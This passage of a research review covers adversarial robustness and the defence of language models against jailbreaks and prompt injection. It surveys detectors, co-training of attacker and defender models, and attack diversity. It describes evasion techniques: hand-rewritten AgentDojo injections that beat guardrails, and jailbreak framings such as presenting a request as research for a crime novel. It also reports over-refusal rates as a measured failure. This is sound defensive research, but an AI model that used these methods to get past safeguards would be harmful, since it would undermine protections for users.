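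R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of an ideal vote with unlimited copies. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is about 1.28 for p = 0.9, because 90% of a bell curve lies below that point.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is about 0.64. The guarantee holds inside that radius against every attacker, including one trained later with unlimited computation.

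The radius is small in practical terms. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 3/255 takes the picture just outside the radius. Changing every value by the usual limit of 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white gives one of length 1.73. These changes may not alter the classifier's prediction, but the certificate does not cover them.

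Raising p to 0.999 increases the radius only to about 1.55. Adding more noise also increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the picture harder to recognise, which tends to lower p. A certificate can therefore limit what a new attacker can do within one threat model and still give no guarantee if the attacker makes a different kind of change.

### Several kinds of change to an image

Training against several kinds of change to an input has been harder in practice than in theory, where a developer can combine a perfect attacker for each kind. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh reported that adversarial training against one kind of change gave no guarantee against others and sometimes made a classifier more vulnerable to them. Their classifiers trained on several kinds at once did worse than classifiers trained on each kind separately. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some such trade-off is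 unavoidable on a simple task.

Kang and colleagues tested image classifiers against unforeseen changes, including simulated fog and snow. Resistance to small pixel changes could be a poor guide to resistance to the unforeseen ones.

The limited range of changes in the training data explains these results well, without invoking misleading cues. Training a classifier to ignore tiny changes to each pixel does not require it to ignore fog. But adding the missing kind of change to the training data may weaken the classifier against other kinds, because of the trade-off that Tramèr and Boneh found.

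### Moving an attack to another position

With text, researchers can change where an attack appears without changing the search method. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to resist gradient-based suffixes, then tested them against other attacks.

Resistance carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix one token at a time without using the classifier's gradients. Models of every size gained resistance to BEAST roughly in proportion to what they had gained against the original attack. But both attacks put their text at the end of the input, so the models could equally well have learned a general defence or only a rule about strange endings.

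Training on a weak attack helped less. When the researchers trained models on random suffixes and tested them against the gradient-based attack, the attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, but fell less for larger ones. The researchers suspect that small models learned a simple rule from seeing unexpected suffixes, which helped because they had started out so vulnerable. Larger models may already have benefited from such a rule.

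The next test moved the attack to a point 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that varies between examples. Large models kept most of their resistance. Smaller ones improved more slowly during training, and some stopped improving. Transfer also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's resistance transferred on the spam task but not on the harder task of choosing the less harmful of two conversations.

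As the previous section noted, resistance did not carry over reliably to tokens at the start of the text. This held at every model size and supports the idea that the training taught a rule tied to position.

The defence may also have failed because an attack at the start of the prompt is stronger or works differently. These models process text from left to right, so tokens at the start can influence how the model processes everything after them, while tokens at the end can't change what it has already computed for the earlier text. This test used only one random seed because it required a lot of compute, so it is weaker evidence than the test near the end of the prompt.

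### The same goal in different words

*CoDeL* tested surface cues more directly by rewriting 48 prompt injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark for language models that use tools such as email and calendars. Most benchmark injections are easy to recognise because they order the model to do something unrelated to its current task, and the model's behaviour changes immediately if it obeys.

The developers rewrote each injection by hand so that the harmful request looked like part of a plausible workflow. The model would carry out several reasonable steps before doing what the attacker wanted. The developers kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the targeted tool the same.

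| Defence | Success of original injections | Success of rewritten injections |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign | 0.062 | 0.208 |
| TSGuard | 0.083 | 0.542 |
| PIGuard | 0.146 | 0.333 |

The number of cases in which the attacker succeeded rose from 3 to 10 against Meta SecAlign, from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, and from 7 to 16 against PIGuard. With only 48 cases, the increase for Meta SecAlign could be partly due to chance, but the increase for TSGuard is far too large to be explained that way.

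A good rewrite may also be more persuasive to an undefended model, which would explain part of the increase without any fault in the defences. This is less likely to be the full explanation for TSGuard, a guardrail model that performed barely better than no defence on the rewritten injections. TSGuard seems to have relied heavily on features that the rewriting removed.

The rewrites changed the order of the model's actions as well as the wording, so "surface" here has to include an attack's timing. They were written by people who were also developing a competing defence, trained on attacks of this kind. Still, the tested defences failed even though the attacks' goal, position and target stayed the same, which is hard to explain unless those defences depended on how the original injections were written.

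### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested the opposite mistake, in which a detector blocks harmless text because it resembles an attack. They trained three detectors and evaluated four existing ones. Their two neural detectors were fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa and DistilBERT, both fairly small language models. On ordinary test data, both had an F1 score of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

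The results depended on what changed between training and testing:

- **Known disguises.** Both detectors caught about 99% of attacks that used altered letters or invisible characters. The training data had included the same kinds of disguise, so this shows little about new ones.
- **Subject matter.** DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks written in medical, legal or financial language, but only 44% of those written in the language of computer code. It also flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, though that figure varied a lot between training runs.
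- **Format.** The researchers wrapped harmless prompts in a data format, surrounded them with other text, or put an official-looking instruction in front. DeBERTa flagged 81% of the results. The prompts came from a deliberately difficult set, of which it flagged 38% without these changes.

That difficult set contained harmless prompts about subjects such as security and writing instructions for language models. Some came from public collections, and the researchers wrote the rest for the test. They then added 419 similar harmless prompts to the training data and retrained the detectors.

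| Detector | Source of harmless prompts | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | Public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | Public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The new examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts of the same style but made little difference elsewhere. DistilBERT's improvement on public prompts was not statistically significant across the five training runs. Results showed no clear trend across 100, 200, 300 and all 419 new examples, so more prompts in the same style would probably not have helped.

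A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. DeBERTa was confidently wrong about 32% of the difficult harmless prompts, giving them scores above 0.9. When Shire and Kim required an F1 score of at least 0.95, the lowest false-alarm rate DeBERTa could reach on the public prompts still averaged about 23%.

Their third detector was a simple model that gives each word or pair of words a weight, so the researchers could see what it had learned. Words such as "disregard", "internal" and "hidden" made it much more likely to classify a prompt as an attack. About 23% of the harmless public prompts contained words associated with overriding instructions. For example, the model flagged a question about why one such phrase would be risky in a legal research tool.

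The neural detectors may rely on similar associations. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained constructions such as a request to "act as" someone, and 25% of those that did not. But nobody inspected its internal features, and Shire and Kim present reliance on surface cues as a hypothesis. They also did not test whether adding training examples that matched the public prompts would reduce these false alarms. Better coverage might be enough to remove many of them.

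### Leaving out a whole dataset

A standard test can hide this failure when the training and test examples come from the same sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much difference this makes for classifiers that detect jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The main classifier was linear and took a language model's internal activations as input.

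In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher divides the pooled examples into parts, then trains on all but one part and tests on the remaining one. Examples from every dataset can appear on both sides. Fomin compared this with leaving out one dataset at a time, training on the others, and testing on the dataset left out. (Two of the 18 were so similar that this test treated them as one.)

The comparison used the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four language models, cross-validation overstated the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

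Accuracy on individual datasets varied more than these averages show. Leaving one collection of attempts to extract a password out of training lowered test accuracy on that collection from 99.5% to 79.4%, while leaving out another dataset lowered accuracy by only about one point. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in a left-out dataset of injections against tool-using models, but with Qwen-3.5-2B it caught none.

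The design of these benchmarks makes shortcuts easy to learn. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so any feature that identified one of these sources also revealed the correct label. For example, every prompt from one email collection was harmless, so a classifier could learn that text formatted like an office email is harmless. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset, and it achieved accuracy of up to 96.6%.

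Mixed datasets had the problem too. On five that contained both attacks and harmless prompts, the average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points.

Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. If the main problem were a lack of examples of each type, this should have reduced accuracy much more than leaving out one dataset. It did for harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. But accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% for jailbreaks, and from 62.3% to 61.6% for injections hidden in other material.

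Training on other datasets in the same category therefore seems to have done little to help the classifier detect these attacks in a new dataset. This suggests that the problem isn't simply a shortage of examples. The test is imperfect, however, because some mixed datasets left in the training data also contained jailbreaks and attempts to override instructions.

All of these tests used fixed attacks, so even a small gap would not show that a detector can withstand a freshly trained attacker.

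### Why removing the shortcuts did not help

Fomin looked for the shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. If a feature reflects attacks in general, its weight in the classifier should stay similar when one dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset cut its weight to less than half or reversed its sign.

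By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B (44%) were shortcuts. The count depends on the threshold, and Llama's share ranged from 14% to 56% under other reasonable thresholds.

Removing the 14 features lowered Llama's AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. They show only that the classifier uses dataset-specific information.

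Fomin then tried seven standard fixes, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in overall performance on left-out datasets.

| Fix | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier's features to hide the source dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, in two versions | −1.0 and −0.5 |
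| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | About 0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. Fomin did not tune every method exhaustively, so a better version of one might do more.

The second fix in the table is the most informative because it should have helped if dataset cues were separate from the signs of an attack. Instead, it lowered performance by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed performance by only about 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the particular directions removed. The effect also varied greatly, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one collection of injections and falling by 34 on another.

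Most likely, the same directions carry information about both the source of a prompt and whether it is an attack. If so, a developer who deletes the source cues also deletes some of the information the detector needs. To rely on the right features, the detector would have to learn them from training data in which the source cues are no longer correlated with attacks.

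## Does training attacker and defender together produce defences that last?

Co-training trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other, so the defender faces new attacks as it learns. It has made language models considerably more resistant to existing attacks. We don't know whether that resistance lasts, because the main results in the leading papers don't include tests against an attacker trained against the finished defender. Researchers have run that test in small games, where defenders trained against many opponents took longer to beat but could still be beaten.

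### Going round in circles

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest opponent. If the opponent plays rock, the program learns paper. The next opponent learns scissors, so the program learns rock, and the cycle continues. The program learns to beat each opponent, but after a thousand rounds of training it is as easy to beat as it was at the start.

One remedy is to train against a mixture of all past opponents. Fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951, gives every past strategy equal weight. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the list of past strategies might start with only rock. Each new entry is the move that scores best on average against a random draw from the list, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. If two moves are equally good, the new entry is the one that differs from the last entry. The list begins rock, paper, paper, scissors,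 scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock. When it has 100 entries, 34 are rock, 33 are paper and 33 are scissors, and the best reply to this list gains only 0.01 points per game on average.

The list as a whole approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, but its newest entry still loses every game to the right reply. A developer would therefore have to deploy a random mixture of past defenders, or train one model that plays as well as the mixture.

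In the nine-round Go experiment, KataGo kept beating its earlier attackers but still lost to the next one, so forgetting old opponents is not the only problem.

### Policy-space response oracles

Most games have far too many strategies to list. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to trained networks with a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained network. PSRO keeps a growing population of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

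1. Play the two populations against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to give each policy a weight.
3. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn according to these weights.
4. Add the new policies to the populations.

Several older methods are special cases with particular choices of weights. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives the circular training described above, and equal weights give fictitious play. The "double oracle" method uses the weights that form an equilibrium of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, it adds each of the three strategies once and then stops, because no further reply does better. In the worst case, it must add every strategy in the game.

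*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) explains that the equilibrium of the table approaches that of the full game as new policies are added to the populations. This assumes that training finds good replies, but *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and may fail to find a good reply in a complex task. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games needed to fill in the table as the method's main use of compute.

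Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents overfit to the partner they trained with. They trained pairs of agents in a laser tag game, then matched agents from different runs of the same training. The combined reward fell by 34% to 72%, depending on the map. With a faster, approximate version of PSRO, it fell by only 6% to 15%.

In a small poker game, PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents than a neural version of fictitious play did. But the neural version was less exploitable, meaning that it lost less to the best possible opponent. A defender can therefore do better against fixed opponents and still be easier for a new attacker to beat.

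### Eighty opponents at once

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested a form of population-based training in which one defender trains against many opponents that are also learning. The opponents had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting parameters. Training alternated between updating the opponents against a fixed defender and updating the defender against fixed opponents. They then froze the defender and trained new attackers against it.

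In their version of laser tag, they compared ordinary self-play with populations of 20 to 80 opponents. Every defender trained for 25 million time steps. New attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating the self-play defenders, and almost twice as many for defenders that had faced 80 opponents. The results were noisy, and the benefit of adding opponents shrank as the population grew.

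Each opponent trained for as long as the defender did, so not quite doubling the training an attacker needed took about 80 times as much computation. Attackers that kept training after that point beat the population-trained defenders on average. Against the self-play defenders, average attacker results got worse after 20 million steps, probably because the attackers' training became unstable. Measuring results only at the end of the 50-million-step attack would therefore have favoured self-play.

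The other game, Simple Push, gave a better result for less computation. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Training the uninformed player against two opponents protected it about as well as training it against 16. To beat this defender, new attackers had to train for at least as many steps as it had, and even those that trained twice as long won by only a modest margin.

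Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push allows only a handful. If they are right, a chatbot would probably need to train against a very large population of opponents, or one chosen much more carefully than by varying the random seed.

OpenAI has since used a population on a far larger scale, with many defenders instead of many attackers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a varied group of language models that were learning at the same time, so that it would not specialise in the quirks of one model. The attacker earned a reward for a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the injection and completing the user's task, so simply refusing every task earned no reward.

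OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6, which it described as its most robust model against prompt injection at the time. But Wallace and colleagues say robustness "remains far from solved".

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to play both attacker and defender. Half the rounds of their method, Self-RedTeam, start with a harmful request and half with a harmless one. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier then judges the exchange, and the rewards for both roles update the same parameters.

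The core of the game is zero-sum, so the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The defender gains from harmless answers and loses from harmful ones. It also gains from refusing harmful prompts and loses from refusing harmless ones, which discourages it from refusing everything. The attacker gets a further reward for preserving the intent of the original request, because otherwise it could turn every harmless request into a harmful one.

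Liu and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of this game, a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. They assume that a refusal scores zero and an unsafe response scores less than zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt gave it a negative score, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the average below zero, so the game would not have been at equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so the proof does not rule out unsafe responses that the reward model wrongly scores as safe.

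In experiments with Qwen2.5-14B, self-play did better than training on a fixed set of attacks in some tests but not others. On WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 50.5% with fixed attacks and to 37.2% with self-play. On DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks, the two methods were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. (Both also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness.)

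### AdvGame: two models and a pairwise judge

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that will write harmful attacks on request is not a safe defender. Their method, AdvGame, uses two separate models and updates both at every training step.

The attacker writes two versions of each request, and the defender gives two answers to each version. Another language model, the judge, picks the better of the two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them. For a harmless request, the judge picks the more helpful answer, so a defender that always refuses will lose these comparisons. For a harmful request, it picks the better "deflection", a safe reply that offers related information.

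The attacker is trained to make the defender comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones. An attack that changes the meaning of the request always ranks below one that preserves it.

These goals conflict with the defender's but are not their exact opposite, so the game is not zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues avoided a zero-sum design because it would let the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. However, *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's guarantees do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. An attacker with some other goal might also do more damage than the one in training.

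Using Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, here combined with existing jailbreaks. Lower figures are better.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
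| No averaged copies of the models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

To explain the last row, the full method generates training attacks and answers with copies of the two models. Each copy's parameters are a running average of the original model's, which makes training more stable.

Letting the attacker improve halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The judge and the averaged copies mattered more on all three benchmarks. Much of AdvGame's success therefore seems to come from better training methods in general rather than from an adapting attacker.

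### AdvGRPO: a head start for the attacker

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train the attacker alone against a frozen model. They then co-train the attacker and defender by alternating every ten steps which model is trained and which stays frozen. They call the method AdvGRPO, after GRPO, a learning algorithm that generates a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

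The attacker earns one reward when the defender's answer fulfils the harmful request and another for writing a coherent prompt that keeps to the goal and the assigned strategy. The defender earns one reward for safe answers to attacks and another for helpful answers to harmless requests. Every batch of defender training contains both kinds of request, so a defender that refused everything would lose the helpfulness reward. AdvGRPO puts the rewards on a common scale before combining them, because a reward that varies a lot could otherwise outweigh the others.

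The head start matters because of how GRPO compares attempts. Suppose the defender gives eight answers to an attack, and seven are safe (a score of 1) and one is harmful (a score of 0). The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. GRPO then assigns each answer

advantage = (score − average) / standard deviation

which is about −2.6 for the harmful answer and +0.4 for each safe one. If all eight answers are safe, they all get zero, and the defender learns nothing from that attack. A weak attacker would produce mostly groups like this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

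*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) adjusts the training schedule instead. The attacker gets two updates for each defender update, and the defender trains only when at least four successful attacks are available.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran AdvGRPO three times with the head start and three times without it. Without it, the average attack success rate rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench, from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak, and from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN. But the runs varied widely. On WildJailbreak, the standard deviation without the head start was 16.9 points, so the 10.3-point difference could easily be chance.

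### MAGIC: a conflicting result

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses two models and alternates between training them, starting with the defender. Before co-training, it trains the attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. Its rewards resemble Self-RedTeam's, including the penalty for refusing harmless requests.

Their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B do not support the idea that a stronger attacker always produces a more robust defender:

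| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary model as attacker, without preparation | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

Full MAGIC let through more attacks than any of the simpler versions but also answered more harmless prompts. In this experiment, training against a prepared, adapting attacker mainly helped the defender distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones instead of refusing too often. Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower attack success with a stronger attacker, so the two papers disagree on whether a stronger attacker makes the defender more robust. They used different judges and training data, and neither isolates the reason for the difference.

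### Comparing the defenders

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three of these methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates. The last two show how often the model answered harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Linux process.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
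|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The best AdvGRPO run matched AdvGame on HarmBench but let through more than twice as many attacks on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker came to rely on a narrow set of framings, causing this gap. Training data may partly explain AdvGame's lead on WildJailbreak, since AdvGame's training requests came from WildJailbreak and AdvGRPO's harmful requests did not.

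The larger attacker made the AdvGRPO defender more robust, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%. Some of the extra robustness may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

The rows for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame are not strictly comparable with the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied them from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge and measured a 31.6% attack success rate on HarmBench for the undefended model, compared with 18.8% in the table. Self-RedTeam roughly halved that 31.6% rate. Paulus and colleagues also found that the undefended model answered only 82.4% of XSTest prompts, so AdvGame lowered that figure by about one percentage point, not the 14 points calculated from the table.

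Self-RedTeam's result on DAN is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%, but separate tests of the published model by Paulus and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues showed almost no change. The studies used different judges, and the published model may not be the version Liu and colleagues evaluated.

Results for one model may not carry over to another. When Paulus and colleagues applied AdvGame to Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

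### How the researchers tested the finished defenders

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defenders only on benchmarks such as DAN, which are fixed attacks. The other three groups also ran existing automated attacks against their finished defenders. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% |
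| Self-RedTeam | AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | X-Teaming | 88% | 80% |
| AdvGame | PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| AdvGame | TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| AdvGame | GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |
| MAGIC | PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| MAGIC | TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| MAGIC | GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| MAGIC | AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% |

These attacks search for prompts that work on the particular defender, which makes them a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise prompts, GCG uses the defender's gradients, and X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns. But these are general-purpose attacks that don't train an attacker model against the finished defender, and Paulus and colleagues ran theirs with default settings.

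With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's trained attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the undefended model and 11.3% against the AdvGame defender. The drop is weak evidence about new attackers, because the defender was trained against this attacker throughout its training.

A more recent self-play method has a similar limitation. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports that attack success against its Qwen defender fell from 17.0% to 7.7%, but the attacker was untrained. Training raised the attacker's success against the undefended model from 17.0% to 29.0%, so a trained attacker would probably have succeeded more often against the defender too.

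### Why stable training does not show an equilibrium

The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam requires an equilibrium over all possible attackers. In practice, researchers observe two reward curves levelling off, which can happen far from such an equilibrium.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, the attacker and the defender both learn rock and paper, but neither discovers scissors. The defender settles on paper. The attacker's best reply is also paper, so every game is a tie and neither side can improve. Training has reached an equilibrium of the game without scissors, but a new attacker who plays scissors will beat the defender every time.

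In terms of the exploitability formula from earlier,

max over a in A_train of u(a, π) ≤ max over a in A of u(a, π)

where A_train is the set of attackers that the training process could produce and A is the set that the threat model allows. Co-training tries to lower the left side. The right side determines how well the defence withstands a new attacker, and it can stay high.

For language models, A_train may be much smaller than A. The attacker is usually a single model of modest size. AdvGame also penalises the attacker for producing text that differs greatly from what it wrote before training, which keeps attacks readable but excludes the strange strings that GCG finds. This fits the results above, where GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame's defender and PAIR only 7.2%.

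The attacker can also stop improving before it reaches the best attack in A_train, and then even the left side is higher than the training curves suggest. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one equilibrium, but only for idealised players that can adjust their response to each prompt separately. In a neural network, the same parameters affect the responses to many prompts, so an update that fixes one response can make another worse.

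Wen and colleagues pitted attackers against defenders from different stages of training and concluded that their game had reached an equilibrium. They also proved that the defender never gives an unsafe response at the equilibrium they were aiming for. Yet AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against their defender in 54.7% of cases. Part of this figure reflects a change of judge, since harmful requests counted as successes 13.4% of the time even with no attack applied. The other 41 percentage points are hard to explain unless the defender was still far from that equilibrium.

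Researchers who co-train models already have most of what they need for a better test. Before co-training, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker that succeeded on 79% of requests against a frozen GPT-4.1, using one prompt per request. They could repeat this training against their finished defender, starting from several different attackers, and report how the attackers' success rate changes with more training.

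## Can training attacks be made more varied, and does variety help?

Developers can make training attacks more varied by rewarding an attacker for strategies it has not used before, or by searching systematically through different kinds of attack. RETA and CoDeL, two defences against prompt injection that use these methods, resisted new attacks better than most of the defences they were compared with. Variety probably contributed, but neither project separated its effect from the effects of stronger attacks and better training.

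### Why a rewarded attacker repeats itself

Suppose an attacker model uses two strategies equally often. Strategy A succeeds 80% of the time and strategy B 60%. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that score above average more frequent, so suppose each training step multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.05. After 100 steps, the odds are about 131 to 1. The attacker's overall success rate has risen only from 70% to almost 80%, but B now makes up less than 1% of the attacks a defender would train on.

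This narrowing is called attack diversity collapse. It does little harm if the aim is to break one defender, since one working strategy is enough. But it matters when developers reuse the attacks as training data, because the defender also has to stop strategies missing from that data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attacker in AdvGRPO, their co-training method, came to present almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They explain that the training reinforces any framing that reliably works and gives the attacker no incentive to try another.

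### Different words, same strategy

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. Entropy measures how spread out these choices are, so an obvious remedy is to keep the entropy high. But if each text uses exactly one strategy, the entropy of an attacker's texts splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(strategy) + H(text | strategy)

The last term measures how much the wording varies within a strategy. An attacker with one strategy and 1,024 equally likely phrasings has an entropy of 10 bits. An attacker with eight strategies and 16 phrasings of each, all equally likely, has an entropy of only 7 bits, although its attacks would be far more useful for training.

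Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on individual tokens. One adds a reward for entropy in the first five tokens of the attack, where the framing usually begins. The other, called OPEFO, rescales the training updates so that entropy stays roughly constant. The researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps each and sampled eight attacks per request.

| | No remedy | Entropy reward | OPEFO |
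|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

OPEFO changed very little. The entropy reward made the attacks somewhat more varied but less successful, and a slightly stronger reward made the attacker write incoherent text. With the reward, the attacker also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues still counted these as one strategy, because each put the harmful request inside an innocent fictional or professional scenario.

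That is a judgement from reading samples, and a different reader might count several strategies. They did not test whether a defender that learns to resist one of these settings also resists the others, which is what matters for training.

### Rewarding new strategies

Several earlier methods reward variety directly. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* lists a "curiosity" reward for novel attacks and a method by Beutel and colleagues that rewards attacks for differing from past attempts. The paper recommends tracking the mix of attacks as well as their success rate, which can hide a collapse in variety.

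The difficulty is measuring how different two attacks are. A common method converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and measures the distance between embeddings. *CoFiBreak* (2026) shows that this distance depends partly on what the attacker is asking for, so two attacks with the same strategy can look far apart just because their goals differ.

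CoFiBreak instead has a language model classify each attack's strategy, and also rewards varied content independently of the goal. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest earlier method. However, the list of strategies is fixed in advance, so the reward cannot account for strategies outside it. The developers hope the attacks will help train guardrails, but they did not train a defender on them.

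Quality-diversity search instead keeps an archive of distinct solutions. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) describes the best-known version, MAP-Elites. The user chooses some features, such as an attack's length and style, and divides their possible values into cells. A new solution enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there. Solutions compete only within their own cell, so a weak but unusual attack can survive and serve as the starting point for a better one.

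Dharna and colleagues built a version that needs no features chosen in advance. For each new solution, it finds the most similar one in the archive and asks a language model whether the two are really different. They tested it in a game where the attacker tries to extract a password from a chatbot with seven levels of protection. Against the sixth level, the attackers it found won 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that kept only one current attacker. Neither method beat the seventh level, which combined several filters.

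They also generated new defences, which soon stopped all 18 of the attackers they had saved for the test. But a simple method with no archive or feedback did this too, and nobody searched for new attackers against the finished defences. The experiment is therefore better evidence that variety helps attackers than that it helps defenders.

### Two templates

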